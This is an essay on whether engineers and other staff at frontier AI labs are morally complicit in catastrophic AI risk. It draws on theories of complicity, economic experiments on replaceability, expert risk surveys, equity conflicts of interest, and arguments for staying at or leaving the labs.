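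Gardner (2007) argues in *Complicity and Causality* that nobody can be complicit without contributing causally. If someone tries to help a criminal and the help has no effect, he may have done wrong, but he isn't an accomplice. Gardner adds that help can contribute to a crime without being necessary for it. If a burglar breaks in with a crowbar his neighbour lent him, the neighbour helped, even if the burglar could easily have got in another way.

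The legal philosopher John Gardner considers an arms dealer who says that if he didn't sell the weapons, someone else would. The dealer's sales replace those a competitor would have made, but Gardner denies that the two simply cancel out, because the dealer has to answer for his own sales in a way that he doesn't for his competitor's. Preventing the competitor's sales can justify his own only if that was why he made them, which few arms dealers could credibly claim.

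This condition helps to explain why George sounds better than the arms dealer. The rival's enthusiasm is part of George's reason for taking the job if he takes it to slow the research down, but not if he takes it for the money and thinks of the rival afterwards. An engineer who says she keeps a more reckless person out of her job could ask herself whether she would give it up to someone more careful. If she wouldn't, keeping reckless people out is probably not why she is there.

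A consequentialist will object that George's motives make no difference to anyone the gas kills. That is fair as a point about what George should do, because a good reason for taking the job is still good if he overlooks it. Gardner's condition is more convincing as a limit on how George can defend himself later. Gardner also thinks everyone has reason to prevent wrongdoing, whoever commits it, though people are usually better placed to prevent their own. His view therefore doesn't require people to avoid doing wrong themselves whatever the consequences.

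Bazargan-Forward agrees that ordinary causation explains most complicity. If a man asks a friend to commit a murder, knowing there is a 60% chance that the friend will do it, he is as liable for the death as if he had built a killing machine that works 60% of the time. Blomberg reaches a similar conclusion in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*. In his example, someone who wants a man dead truthfully tells a violent acquaintance that the man murdered the acquaintance's loved one. The acquaintance freely chooses revenge, but the informer intended that choice and is also fully to blame for the revenge.

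Bazargan-Forward offers another reason to hold helpers liable even when they made no difference, which is that they authorised someone to act for them. Suppose a disabled woman asks a friend to clean up her front yard, and the friend agrees. The friend later drives past the house without knowing whose it is, cleans the yard because she can't stand the sight of it, and carelessly ruins the neighbours' orchids. The request didn't cause any of this, yet Bazargan-Forward thinks the woman owes the neighbours something, because her friend had agreed to act on her behalf. Similarly, the people who gave money to hire an assassin accepted the villain's promise to use it for that purpose. On this view, even a donor whose money was never spent is liable for the murder. The liability is greater if the stakes are high or the agreement is formal.

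Gardner would presumably say that the donor whose money lay unspent tried to help with a murder and failed. Trying to have a man killed is itself a serious wrong, so this judgment is not as lenient as it may seem. His view is also more sensible about an engineer whose training method the lab tested and threw away. She meant to contribute, but nothing she did is in the model, so it would be odd to hold her responsible for what people do with it.

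### A reluctant engineer and a cleaner

On Kutz's account, someone can take part in a wrong without sharing the aim that makes it wrong. Suppose the reinforcement learning engineer thinks her lab is reckless and would be delighted if a regulator shut the project down. On this account, her attitude does little to excuse her. She fits her code to her colleagues' code and repairs it when it breaks theirs, so she evidently intends to do her part in building the model. Kutz's view seems right, because a navigator who hated the raid on Dresden still guided his aircraft there. Ben, who reads out directions for a drunk driver he has begged to stop, also has a participatory intention, although his cooperation is only material.

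Bazargan-Forward's idea of authorisation is harder to apply to the engineer. The lab has asked her to act on its behalf, which may make the lab liable for her mistakes, but she hasn't asked the lab to do anything for her. Investors who gave the lab money to build the model are much more like the donors to the assassination fund. Bazargan-Forward does think that people who cooperate can become liable for what the others do, so he could say that the engineer and her colleagues have agreed to act for one another. But a reluctant employee who signed a contract with the company may not have agreed to that. Her own causal contribution is a simpler reason to hold her responsible.

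Kutz can say that someone who cleans the lab's offices, and would do the same work for an insurance company, doesn't intend to take part in building a model. But in a much-repeated and probably invented story, a janitor at NASA tells President Kennedy that he is helping to put a man on the Moon. If the lab's cleaner feels the same pride in his work, he seems to acquire a participatory intention, and with it a share of responsibility for whatever the lab does. A bored colleague who mops just as well would have no such share, yet a little pride shouldn't make that much difference to a person's responsibility.

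Gardner can treat both cleaners alike. Clean offices probably help the engineers slightly, so each cleaner has something to justify, and the need to earn a living easily justifies it. The engineer contributes far more and knows far more about the project, so she needs a much better justification. Kutz's account is still a good answer to people who planned something terrible together and then each plead that they did only a small part. For a workforce as varied as a lab's, it is more useful to ask what each person contributed and knew.

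### How people use the excuse

Economists have tested how people behave when they can use such excuses. In the experiment in *Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013), people chose between money and the life of a mouse. According to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, 124 people decided alone, and 46% accepted a mouse's death for €10 or less. Another 72 people bargained in pairs over how to split up to €20, and the mouse died if they agreed on a price. Of the sellers in these pairs, 72% were willing to let it die. According to Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013), a third group traded in a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers, and the price of a life fell dramatically.

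Falk and Szech concluded that markets weaken people's moral values. But a seller paired with one buyer couldn't claim that someone else would have sold the mouse, because it lived if she refused. That excuse was plausible only in the larger market, where a buyer she refused could go to another seller.

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, noticed another problem: the people who decided alone had chosen once, while the pairs had traded ten times. In their own experiment, participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs, but if they did, the researchers would not donate 60 francs towards surgery for a leprosy patient. When everybody chose once, 41.2% of those deciding alone and 41.8% of those bargaining were willing to give up the donation for ten francs or less. When they chose ten times, the figures rose to 69.4% and 74.5%.

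So repetition, not bargaining, explained the difference. These higher figures count anyone who gave in even once, but the share was still about 57% in both groups when Bartling and colleagues used each person's median choice. An engineer should probably worry more about repetition than about markets, because she can decide again every morning whether to work on a project.

Falk and colleagues' mouse experiment more closely resembled a large organisation, because the people in groups couldn't be sure that their own choices would matter. In the comparison condition, 124 people each chose alone between €10 and one mouse's life. Another 128 chose in groups of eight. Each could take €10, but if at least one of them did, all eight of the group's mice died. A significantly larger share took the money in groups than alone, and all the groups' mice died. People who thought their own choice was unlikely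 to decide the outcome were more willing to take the money.

The results were similar when participants could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. In one version they chose in turn, and almost nobody gave up the €10 after learning that someone before them had taken the money.

The participants may have correctly judged that refusing would achieve little, rather than acted in bad faith. Suppose each person has a 46% chance of taking the money, as in Falk and Szech's first group. The chance that all seven other members refuse is then 0.54⁷, or about 1 in 75. The eighth person therefore gives up €10 to save about a tenth of a mouse on average, while someone deciding alone gives up the same €10 to save a whole mouse. A consequentialist would expect more people to take the money in groups.

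In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir tested whether people act more selfishly when another participant could take the selfish option if they declined it. The possible replacement made people more selfish only when they didn't share a norm that the selfish act was immoral. People who work on AI disagree about whether capability work is wrong, so the excuse that someone else would do it may be persuasive in a lab. This is a guess, because the experiments involved small sums of money rather than careers.

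These experiments measure what people do, so they cannot show whether the excuse is sound. People might use a good argument because it suits them, or reject it because their friends would disapprove. Andrew Fastow, who helped hide the energy company Enron's losses as its finance chief and went to prison, seems to have accepted that he was replaceable but rejected the excuse. Falk and colleagues quote him as saying, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it."

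### How scarce frontier researchers are

Some people at the labs can't use the excuse that someone else would do their work, because nobody could replace them. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta disputed how common such offers were, but it hired several OpenAI researchers that summer. In January 2026 two co-founders of Thinking Machines, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief, went back to OpenAI. Companies don't compete like this for people they could easily replace. A researcher who negotiates an enormous salary because nobody else can do her job can't consistently defend her part in the harm by saying that someone else would have done the work.

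The bidding is weaker evidence about everyone else, since a company may pay extra to learn how a rival works or to deprive it of a star researcher. A researcher who leaves one frontier lab for another may slow the first and speed up the second by about as much.

AI is becoming one of the possible replacements. In October 2025 Dario Amodei said that Claude was writing about 90% of the code on many of Anthropic's teams, though he didn't think this meant the company needed fewer engineers. An engineer who mainly writes routine code can now plausibly say that a model would do the work if she refused, but someone would still have to give the model the task and decide whether to use the result. As models write more of the code, the people who choose which experiments to run may become harder to replace, because each of them directs more of the work.

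## Complicity in harms that are risked and disputed

A researcher who chooses a frontier lab's experiments has not yet helped to cause a catastrophe, however hard she would be to replace. The bandits in Glover's example stole beans and the airmen burned a city, but no AI system has wiped out a population, and perhaps none ever will.

A lab that exposes people to an unjustified danger is already doing something wrong, and anyone who helps it can share in that wrong even if no disaster follows. Complicity in the disaster itself is different. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) starts from the common view that people are responsible for an outcome only if they caused it and were aware that they might. If the disaster never happens, nobody has caused it, so nobody can be complicit in it.

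In an 1877 essay, the English mathematician William Clifford imagined a shipowner who suspects that his old ship is unsafe, talks himself out of his doubts and sends it to sea full of emigrants, where it sinks. Clifford then changed the story so that the ship arrives safely, and insisted that the owner was just as guilty. A carpenter who painted over rot in the ship on the owner's orders would share the guilt in both versions. Similarly, Anna did wrong by urging on the drunk driver even if he got everyone home.

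If the ship sinks, the carpenter also owes the victims' families some form of amends. But human extinction would leave nobody to compensate or to hold an inquiry, so any judgment of the engineer's part in risking it has to come beforehand.

Passengers on a dangerous flight may have been wronged even if they land safely. If a man puts one bullet in a revolver, points it at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger on an empty chamber, he has clearly wronged the stranger, even if the stranger never finds out. But every careful driver puts pedestrians in slight danger, and hardly anyone thinks that is wrong. Whether it is wrong to put someone at risk therefore depends partly on how great the danger is and what could justify it.

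### How likely people think a catastrophe is

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill all humans and put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. He added that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

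Other estimates vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, Elon Musk at around 20%, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10% to 20%, and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50%. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the chance at 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. At the low end, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the AI researcher Yann LeCun at below 0.01%. These estimates are not all directly comparable, because some are for extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of control.

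In a survey, everyone at least answers the same question. In 2023 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those they contacted. They asked 1,321 of them how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives the mean as 16.2% and the range of the middle 90% of answers as 0% to 70%.

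The wording made some difference. Of those who answered the general question, 47% put the chance at 10% or more. A separate group was asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans losing control of AI, and 51% put the chance at 10% or more, even though the narrower event can't be more likely. The answers are also three years old. The same researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it solved a long-standing problem in mathematics, and AI has since solved several such problems.

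The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction), ran a more recent survey in May and June 2026. It asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. LEAP's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 if AI advances rapidly by 2030, and at 0.08%, 1% and 2% by those years if progress is slow.

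Many informed people think the danger is much smaller. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for the median AI expert. In another survey that year, 64% of computational linguistics researchers rejected the idea that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as nuclear war. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some critics think speculation about extinction distracts people from the discrimination and loss of privacy that AI already causes.

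Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support such percentages. Hinton partly agrees, and told CNN that anyone who gives one is "just making a wild guess". But this objection applies equally to LeCun's figure and Hubinger's. An engineer can't wait for a measurement nobody knows how to make, so she has to see how her conclusion changes across the range of estimates.

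### Weighing the danger against the benefits

The simplest account of when it is wrong to impose a risk compares the expected harm with the expected benefit. LEAP has asked its panel about both. In LEAP's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The median expert also expects rapid progress to raise US life expectancy in 2100 from 85 years to 95, and annual growth in advanced economies in 2050 to 5%, more than double the recent rate.

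The two surveys allow a rough comparison. Rapid progress raises the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 from 2% to 10%, and a catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people at today's population. That adds at least 0.08 × 800 million = 64 million expected deaths. If rapid progress saved 1.1 million people a year from the three diseases between 2050 and 2100, the total would be 55 million lives saved.

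These totals are surprisingly close, but both leave out a lot. A catastrophe might kill everyone rather than a tenth of humanity, and longer lives would add much to the benefits. Many forecasters also doubted that new treatments would soon do much to reduce deaths from the three diseases, because poverty and weak health systems keep those deaths high.

The comparison also leaves out the option of building the same systems later and more safely. Suppose a woman has 40 years left to live, and powerful AI would either kill her at once or give her ten extra years. If labs build it now with a 10% chance of killing everyone, she can expect 0.9 × 50 = 45 years, which is better than 40. But if waiting five years would cut the danger to 1%, she can expect slightly less than 0.99 × 50 = 49.5 years, since she might die while waiting. A man of 90 might prefer to gamble now, but most people would do better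 to wait. So the benefits of AI, however large, don't by themselves justify building it quickly.

A better argument for building quickly is that a careful lab at the front of the field keeps more reckless ones from leading it. Beckers's definition of responsibility supports this. He thinks people should first make a bad outcome less likely, and only then reduce the chance that they cause it themselves. If an engineer joined the careful lab because nothing else she could do would lower the total risk as much, then by his definition she would not be responsible for a catastrophe, even if her lab's model caused it.

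The weakness of this argument is that every lab can use it, but at most one is the most careful. Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. But he thought pressure to race eventually forces people to cut corners, and that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead. A lab that uses the argument sincerely should welcome a rule that slows every lab, including itself, because it would then have no careless rivals to stay ahead of.

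### Consent, fair shares and recklessness

Even if the benefits outweigh the risk, the people in danger may not have agreed to take it. A surgeon may perform a dangerous operation on a patient who consents, but not on someone who hasn't consented, even if the surgeon thinks that person would benefit. Nobody can ask 8 billion people individually, so when a risk falls on everyone, the closest thing to consent is a decision by governments that are accountable to them.

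Drivers also put pedestrians at risk without asking permission, but driving is acceptable because nearly everyone benefits from roads, most drivers are sometimes pedestrians, and the law limits how dangerously anyone may drive. A frontier lab compares badly because it puts people who have never used its products at risk, while its staff and investors take much of the profit. LEAP's experts expect rapid AI progress to speed up growth in rich countries much more than in poor ones. However, people in poor countries would gain most from a fall in malaria deaths. The benefits could therefore be shared fairly, but nobody has yet made sure that they will be.

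Recklessness depends on what people believe as well as on the facts. Criminal lawyers commonly call someone reckless if she knows about a serious and unjustified risk and takes it anyway. A lab whose leaders thought the danger was negligible might be careless, but it would not be reckless. When a lab's chief executive has put the danger at 10% or more, and its head of alignment science says there is no plan to deal with it, the lab can't claim it was unaware of the risk and has to argue that the risk is justified.

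Two engineers may therefore do the same work and deserve different judgements. If one agrees with LeCun and the other with Irving, only the second is knowingly risking other people's lives. If she believed the danger was 50% while her managers had never thought about it, she would be more reckless than they are until she told them.

### The verdict at 0.1%, 1% and 10%

Among 8 billion people, a 0.1% chance of extinction amounts to 8 million expected deaths, a 1% chance to 80 million, and a 10% chance to 800 million. If AI saved 1.1 million people a year from the three diseases, saving as many would take about 7, 73 and 727 years respectively. These figures assume that the whole danger comes from the decision to build, and they leave out future generations.

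At 0.1%, there could be a good case for building. Each person's chance of dying would be roughly the same as the yearly risk of death from all causes for a woman in her late thirties in a rich country, and many people would accept that in return for ten more years of life. They should still have a say, and a lab would be reckless to leave out an easy precaution. But an engineer who believed this figure, and worked at a lab that took safety seriously, could reasonably think the benefits were a proportionate reason to help.

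Once the risk reaches 1%, the benefits of AI justify it only if there is no safer way to get them. A town wouldn't let a company fill a dam that had a 1% chance of bursting if another year's work would strengthen it. The engineer should expect her lab to show that waiting wouldn't reduce the danger, and to submit the decision to someone outside the lab.

If an engineer puts the danger at 10%, the only plausible defence for continuing is that the danger would be even greater if her lab stopped. Benefits to medicine and growth can't justify the risk, because most of them would still be available later. If she also thinks her lab is no more careful than its rivals, she is closely involved in helping it do a grave wrong, and an ordinary salary doesn't justify that.

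### When a sincere belief excuses

An engineer who mistakenly believes the work is safe may not be to blame. The theologians held that ignorance excuses a person if she could not have overcome it with reasonable effort, but usually doesn't if she could have. The second kind is called culpable ignorance, and the person is to blame for failing to find out earlier, when she should have.

Clifford's shipowner fits this description even though he sincerely believed his ship was safe when it sailed. He had reached that belief by suppressing his doubts instead of having the ship inspected. MacIntyre's railway controller avoided the evidence altogether. The shipowner is the more relevant warning for people at AI labs, since nearly all of them have heard about the danger.

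How much someone should inquire depends on how bad the outcome could be and how easily she can learn more. The contractor who writes chemistry lessons at home can't find out much about a lab's safety tests, but the reinforcement learning engineer can ask the people who run them. She should also talk to someone who has left the lab over safety and to someone who thinks the danger is tiny, and ask each what they would accept as evidence against their view.

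She can't do this just by asking an AI model. Kauk asked 241 models the survey question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models agree far more than researchers do. Kauk thinks they are probably repeating what people have written, so their answers may give a false impression of consensus.

If the engineer inquires honestly, ends up agreeing with LeCun and turns out to be wrong, she is no more to blame than the pharmacist with the mislabelled bottle. But if she thinks there is even a one in ten chance that Hubinger is right about a 10% danger, she should still act as if the danger were at least 0.1 × 10% = 1%. She would need unusually good evidence to be more than 90% sure that so many informed colleagues are wrong.

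Many people at the labs can't plead ignorance. Anna Wang, who works at Anthropic and was previously at Google DeepMind, called Coxon's fears a "common sentiment amongst my peers". Zeteo asked in reply whether she bore some personal responsibility. The question is fair, though it would be a pity if it discouraged people from admitting what they believe. Saying publicly that the work is dangerous is better than hiding that belief, but someone who says so still needs a reason to keep doing the work.

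### Acting with a doubtful conscience

Some engineers will inquire and still not know whether their work is wrong. Catholic moralists argued for about two hundred years over what a person in that position may do. They agreed that nobody should act while seriously doubting whether the act is permissible. A person has to settle the doubt first, either by learning more or by finding a sound principle for acting when she can't learn more.

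The strictest writers, many of them followers of the theologian Cornelius Jansen, said a person must obey a possible moral rule even when the best arguments are against it. Pope Alexander VIII condemned this view in 1690. The most lenient writers said a person could ignore the rule if there was even a slight argument against it. Pope Innocent XI condemned that view in 1679, the same year he condemned the excuse for the servant with the ladder.

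Three schools remained. Probabiliorists allowed someone to act only if the case for freedom was stronger than the case for the rule. Equiprobabilists required it to be at least as strong. Probabilists allowed her to act on any solid case for freedom, even if the case for the rule was stronger. They used "probable" to mean well supported by reasons or by respected authorities, not statistically likely. The English Jesuit Anthony Terill defended probabilism in the seventeenth century by arguing that a doubtful law, like an unannounced one, can't bind anyone. He insisted that good and learned people must judge the case for freedom solid. Liguori was trained as a probabiliorist, became a probabilist, and later moved towards equiprobabilism.

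Plenty of learned people believe the engineer's work is permissible, but that doesn't settle the matter for a probabilist, because the moralists didn't apply the principle to doubts about facts when someone else's life was at stake. In their standard example, a hunter has no doubt that killing a person is wrong, but he can't tell whether something moving in the bushes is a deer or a man. He may not shoot, however good his reasons for thinking it is a deer.

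Most of the engineer's doubt is of this sort. She knows that she shouldn't help to kill everyone, but she isn't sure whether her work might do so. Probabilism is therefore of little use to her, though it could help with a doubt about morality itself, such as whether a public danger requires the public's consent.

The hunter's rule needs a threshold for how much doubt is too much, because if the smallest doubt were enough, nobody could ever hunt or drive around a bend. The comparison with an engineer is also imperfect, since the hunter can go home without hurting anyone, while she may believe that her lab would leave the field to more reckless people if it withdrew. Still, the hunter is a good model for an engineer who thinks the chance of harm is 10% and continues mainly because she enjoys the work.

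### Equity and colleagues

It is harder to inquire honestly when one of the possible conclusions would cost you a fortune. Labs pay their staff partly in shares. Fortune (2026) reports that when SpaceX sold shares to the public, the stakes of roughly 400 current and former employees became worth more than $100 million each, and it predicts that other AI companies will make many of their staff rich too.

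*Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* argues that this is a basic failure, because the people who decide whether a model is safe to release may lose huge sums if they say no. It proposes paying them in cash rather than equity. In November 2025, when the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic to help shape Claude's character, a critic raised the same concern in an online discussion and asked why he was willing to accept equity.

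An Anthropic employee who held equity replied that it hardly affected his judgement. He had argued inside the company for things that would cost it money and had never noticed his shares influencing him. He had also legally pledged half of them to charity. He thought his friends, his status and his wish to belong distorted his judgement much more.

Another participant answered that people are often unaware of what influences them, so not noticing a bias is poor evidence that it isn't there. Someone else accepted that colleagues might be the worse influence but still concluded that staff should refuse equity, and that they should also have a plan for resisting the views of everyone around them. One argument for keeping equity was that a person who urges colleagues to give up money for safety may be more persuasive if she would lose money with them.

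Carlsmith admitted that he had a conflict of interest. He planned to accept the equity for the time being, partly so that he could donate and partly for his and his family's security. He also planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave. He worried that if only safety staff gave up equity, capability jobs would become more attractive. Paying safety staff the same amount in cash would avoid that.

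The critics are right about people who judge whether a model is safe. Courts don't let a judge hear a case against a company in which she owns shares, even if she sincerely believes she can be fair. The employee's point about colleagues is also convincing, but it is a reason for outsiders to check the decision as well.

Some staff say money couldn't matter to them when their lives are at stake. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance that people survive. There is no reason to doubt him, but he is unlikely to face that choice. He is more likely to have to judge an ambiguous test result before a planned release, when it is easy to find a respectable reason for going ahead.

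An engineer with equity should check her belief more carefully than she would if she had nothing to lose, and other people can reasonably ask her for better evidence, although the equity doesn't show that her belief is false. Coxon avoided part of the problem by leaving Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there vested. He still owned equity in OpenAI, which he criticised as harshly as Anthropic.

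## Staying to change a project or leaving it

Coxon left Anthropic because he thought the AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Joe Carlsmith seems about as worried, yet he joined the company in November 2025. He had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, where he wrote about how AI might escape human control.

Worried lab employees usually say they can do more good inside than outside. For an engineer whose work is closely tied to the danger, this may be the only reason strong enough to justify staying.

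### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

In the post announcing his move to Anthropic, Carlsmith gave a double-digit probability that AI destroys humanity's whole future. He wrote that Anthropic might cause this catastrophe, and that everyone who chooses to work there should face that possibility. In his view, no lab has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He doesn't think better medicine and faster growth currently justify the risk, or that any private company should be able to impose it. He also thinks a wiser world would not allow Anthropic or its rivals to go ahead.

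Carlsmith thinks it is permissible for him to work at Anthropic. His argument begins with the claim that one lab needn't stop alone just because all of them ought to stop. Some people see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab gains by pressing ahead but all would be better off if all held back. If so, perhaps each lab should act as it wants the others to act. Carlsmith replies that some competitors seem determined to race whatever anyone else does, so they would not hold back even if Anthropic did.

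He also thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A frontier lab can study alarming behaviour in the most capable models, share the evidence, set an example to the industry and support regulation with some authority. He thinks these benefits outweigh the company's contribution to the AI race, and he feels worse about the future when he imagines the field without Anthropic. But he is less sure than he would like to be. A fair comparison should include what all of Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, and he distrusts any forecast in which the company does the right thing at a crippling commercial cost.

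Carlsmith doesn't think his decision depends on whether Anthropic does more good than harm, and this part of his argument matters most for complicity. Someone who joins a harmful organisation should expect, by default, to make it more effective at whatever it does, but her own work may have the opposite effect. He knows safety researchers at institutions he thinks are much more likely to be harmful than Anthropic, and he believes they are right to work there.

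His own job is to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He accepts that most of the danger from misaligned AI may come from models that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much. He thought the work was worth trying anyway, partly because AI systems are gaining influence quickly and partly because it suited his training in philosophy.

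Carlsmith is right that an employer's overall effect doesn't settle whether it is wrong to work there. Schindler supplied an army that was doing terrible things, and he acted well. But as Carlsmith recognises, a job can have good results and still be impermissible. To judge whether it is permissible, he relies mostly on an intuition about people he knows, such as Evan Hubinger.

If Anthropic is doing wrong by racing, Carlsmith doesn't share that aim, since he would support the right kind of global ban on building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. His work, writing good instructions for a model, would make sense even if the company slowed down. Under the cooperation framework, his cooperation is therefore material, and the more his work helps the company keep racing, the stronger his reason for doing it must be.

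The same defence is much weaker for the reinforcement learning engineer. Her work furthers the company's, so she can't ignore whether the company does more harm than good, because if it does, she probably does too.

### Karnofsky on the race

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, made a more confident case in a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He had joined Anthropic about six months earlier and is married to its president. He admits that he isn't neutral, and says this is partly why he went there, because nobody would have seen him as independent at a non-profit either.

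Critics of the labs often compare racing to littering, which is wrong because everyone would be better off if people like you stopped. Karnofsky accepts this as a moral principle but denies that it applies to AI. He says too many of the people building AI don't want to slow down, and some don't believe in the risks at all. He would expect only a slight slowdown if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from capability work. He compares worried people who join the race to travellers fighting off tigers, since the travellers aren't breaking any agreement with the tigers. The comparison is too kind to Anthropic, because Anthropic builds frontier models of its own, and fighting tigers doesn't produce more tigers.

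Karnofsky describes several ways for a competitive lab to reduce the danger. It can develop safety measures cheap enough that rivals adopt them too. His example is filters that make it much harder to trick a model into giving dangerous help. Anthropic had to work hard to make them effective, and even harder to make them cheap. A lab can also attract talented staff by being responsible, which puts pressure on its rivals to behave better, and it can tell the public what its models are doing. He says people who take this approach must accept that "the goal is to make the situation better", not to make it good.

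Karnofsky's view of the race has since become harder to defend. He said in the interview that he would have "egg on my face" if it turned out that everyone secretly wished to slow down together, and that he would be very surprised if this described Elon Musk. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Supporting a joint slowdown is easy until someone has to slow down. But if these leaders mean it, the race is partly a coordination problem, which Karnofsky denied, and the principle about littering counts against people who speed it up.

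### Whether labs change their staff

Joe Rogero, who writes about the risks of AI, says several promising software engineers have asked him whether to work at a frontier lab, and he always tells them no. He thinks most safety work there enables or excuses further scaling. He argues that to steer a lab, a newcomer would have to reach a position of influence without adopting its outlook, then push the company against its own financial interest and survive the backlash. He thinks people have already tried this and failed because of the incentives.

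Rogero is also sceptical of people who plan to stay so they can raise the alarm. Senior staff are likely to see the crucial evidence first. A whistleblower can usually act only once, because the company will then keep her away from sensitive work. This gives her a reason to wait for clearer evidence, and she may wait until it is too late.

Remmelt Ellen, another critic, argues in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* that managers can order a safety researcher to do work she never signed up for. Even if they don't, her presence makes the lab look serious about safety, which helps it recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and win customers.

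In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025), the campaigner Holly Elmore tells people at frontier labs to quit. She thinks joining to influence the companies made some sense when they were small, but that one well-meaning recruit can't redirect a company of a thousand people with duties to investors. In her view, most of the damage happens outside the labs, because people who work at a lab, hope to work at one or have friends there stop speaking plainly about the danger. Asked what would happen if all the worried staff left, she answered that almost nothing would change at the labs, but the movement outside would be clearer and more effective.

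The best reply to Rogero is that even a tiny influence can be worth having. One reader noted that raising the chance of a good outcome from 20% to 20.01% would be an incredible accomplishment for one person. Among 8 billion people, that would save an expected 800,000 lives. A reader of Ellen's post argued that beliefs spread within organisations, and that colleagues can dismiss a safety specialist's worries about catastrophe more easily than a capability engineer's.

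These replies show that influence is possible, but Elmore's critics need to show that the worried person usually influences the company, rather than the reverse. One participant in the discussion of her post suspected that almost everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them, which can't be true of everyone. Another asked why labs pay these people so much if they aren't helping. Someone answered that they may be helping the company to build profitable AI without making it any safer, which seems a fair description of what many engineers do.

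Carlsmith published his views at length before he joined, which gives him some protection because other people can see whether they drift. He still doesn't promise to keep them, since he might learn something that changes them. A graduate who has never written down what she thinks about AI risk could change her mind completely within a year without noticing.

### Whether to shame people who stay

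The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wants people to treat work at frontier AI labs as shameful. He argues that people who call AI a threat to every child on Earth, but won't condemn those building it, don't sound as if they believe it. He would ostracise lab staff, including those who work on safety, and later accept back those who blew the whistle on their employers.

Some people discussing his proposal brought up Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps. An alignment researcher at OpenAI, much of whose extended family died in the Holocaust, found the comparison abhorrent and said it did not make him want to talk to the people making it. Another participant preferred to condemn the work rather than the person, because calling someone evil makes it harder for them to change their mind gradually.

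A capability engineer at Anthropic replied that most lab staff don't foresee the harm that Miller foresees, so it is misleading to treat them as if they intended it. This is a good reply to the charge of evil, but, as the engineer conceded, it doesn't clear them of negligence. He put the chance that his own work was a horrible and immensely harmful mistake at around 25%. A hunter who thought there was a 25% chance that his target was a person would be wrong to shoot. The engineer's defence therefore has to rest on his belief that staying away would probably be even more dangerous.

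Miller's best argument is that polite persuasion has had a decade to work, while capabilities have advanced faster than safety. Stigma might succeed where persuasion failed, but it would probably drive the people who care most about doing right out of the labs. Stigma may be more useful for influencing people who haven't joined yet. In *Read “The moral critic of the AI industry”*, Elmore mentions that the writer Mordechai Rorvig described how her public criticism of Carlsmith's move affected his thinking. At Pantex, by contrast, only one worker resigned after the bishop's appeal.

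### Two scientists who left

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, in early 1944. He had already been working on the idea in Britain because he feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. Late that year he learned that Germany had given up its own attempt, so he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Most of his colleagues had also joined because they feared a German bomb, but hardly anyone else left when that reason was gone.

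Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project didn't stop the bomb. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his example couldn't influence them. People who protested from inside didn't stop it either. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 others at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition to President Truman, which he probably never saw, urging him not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had first made surrender terms public and Japan had refused them.

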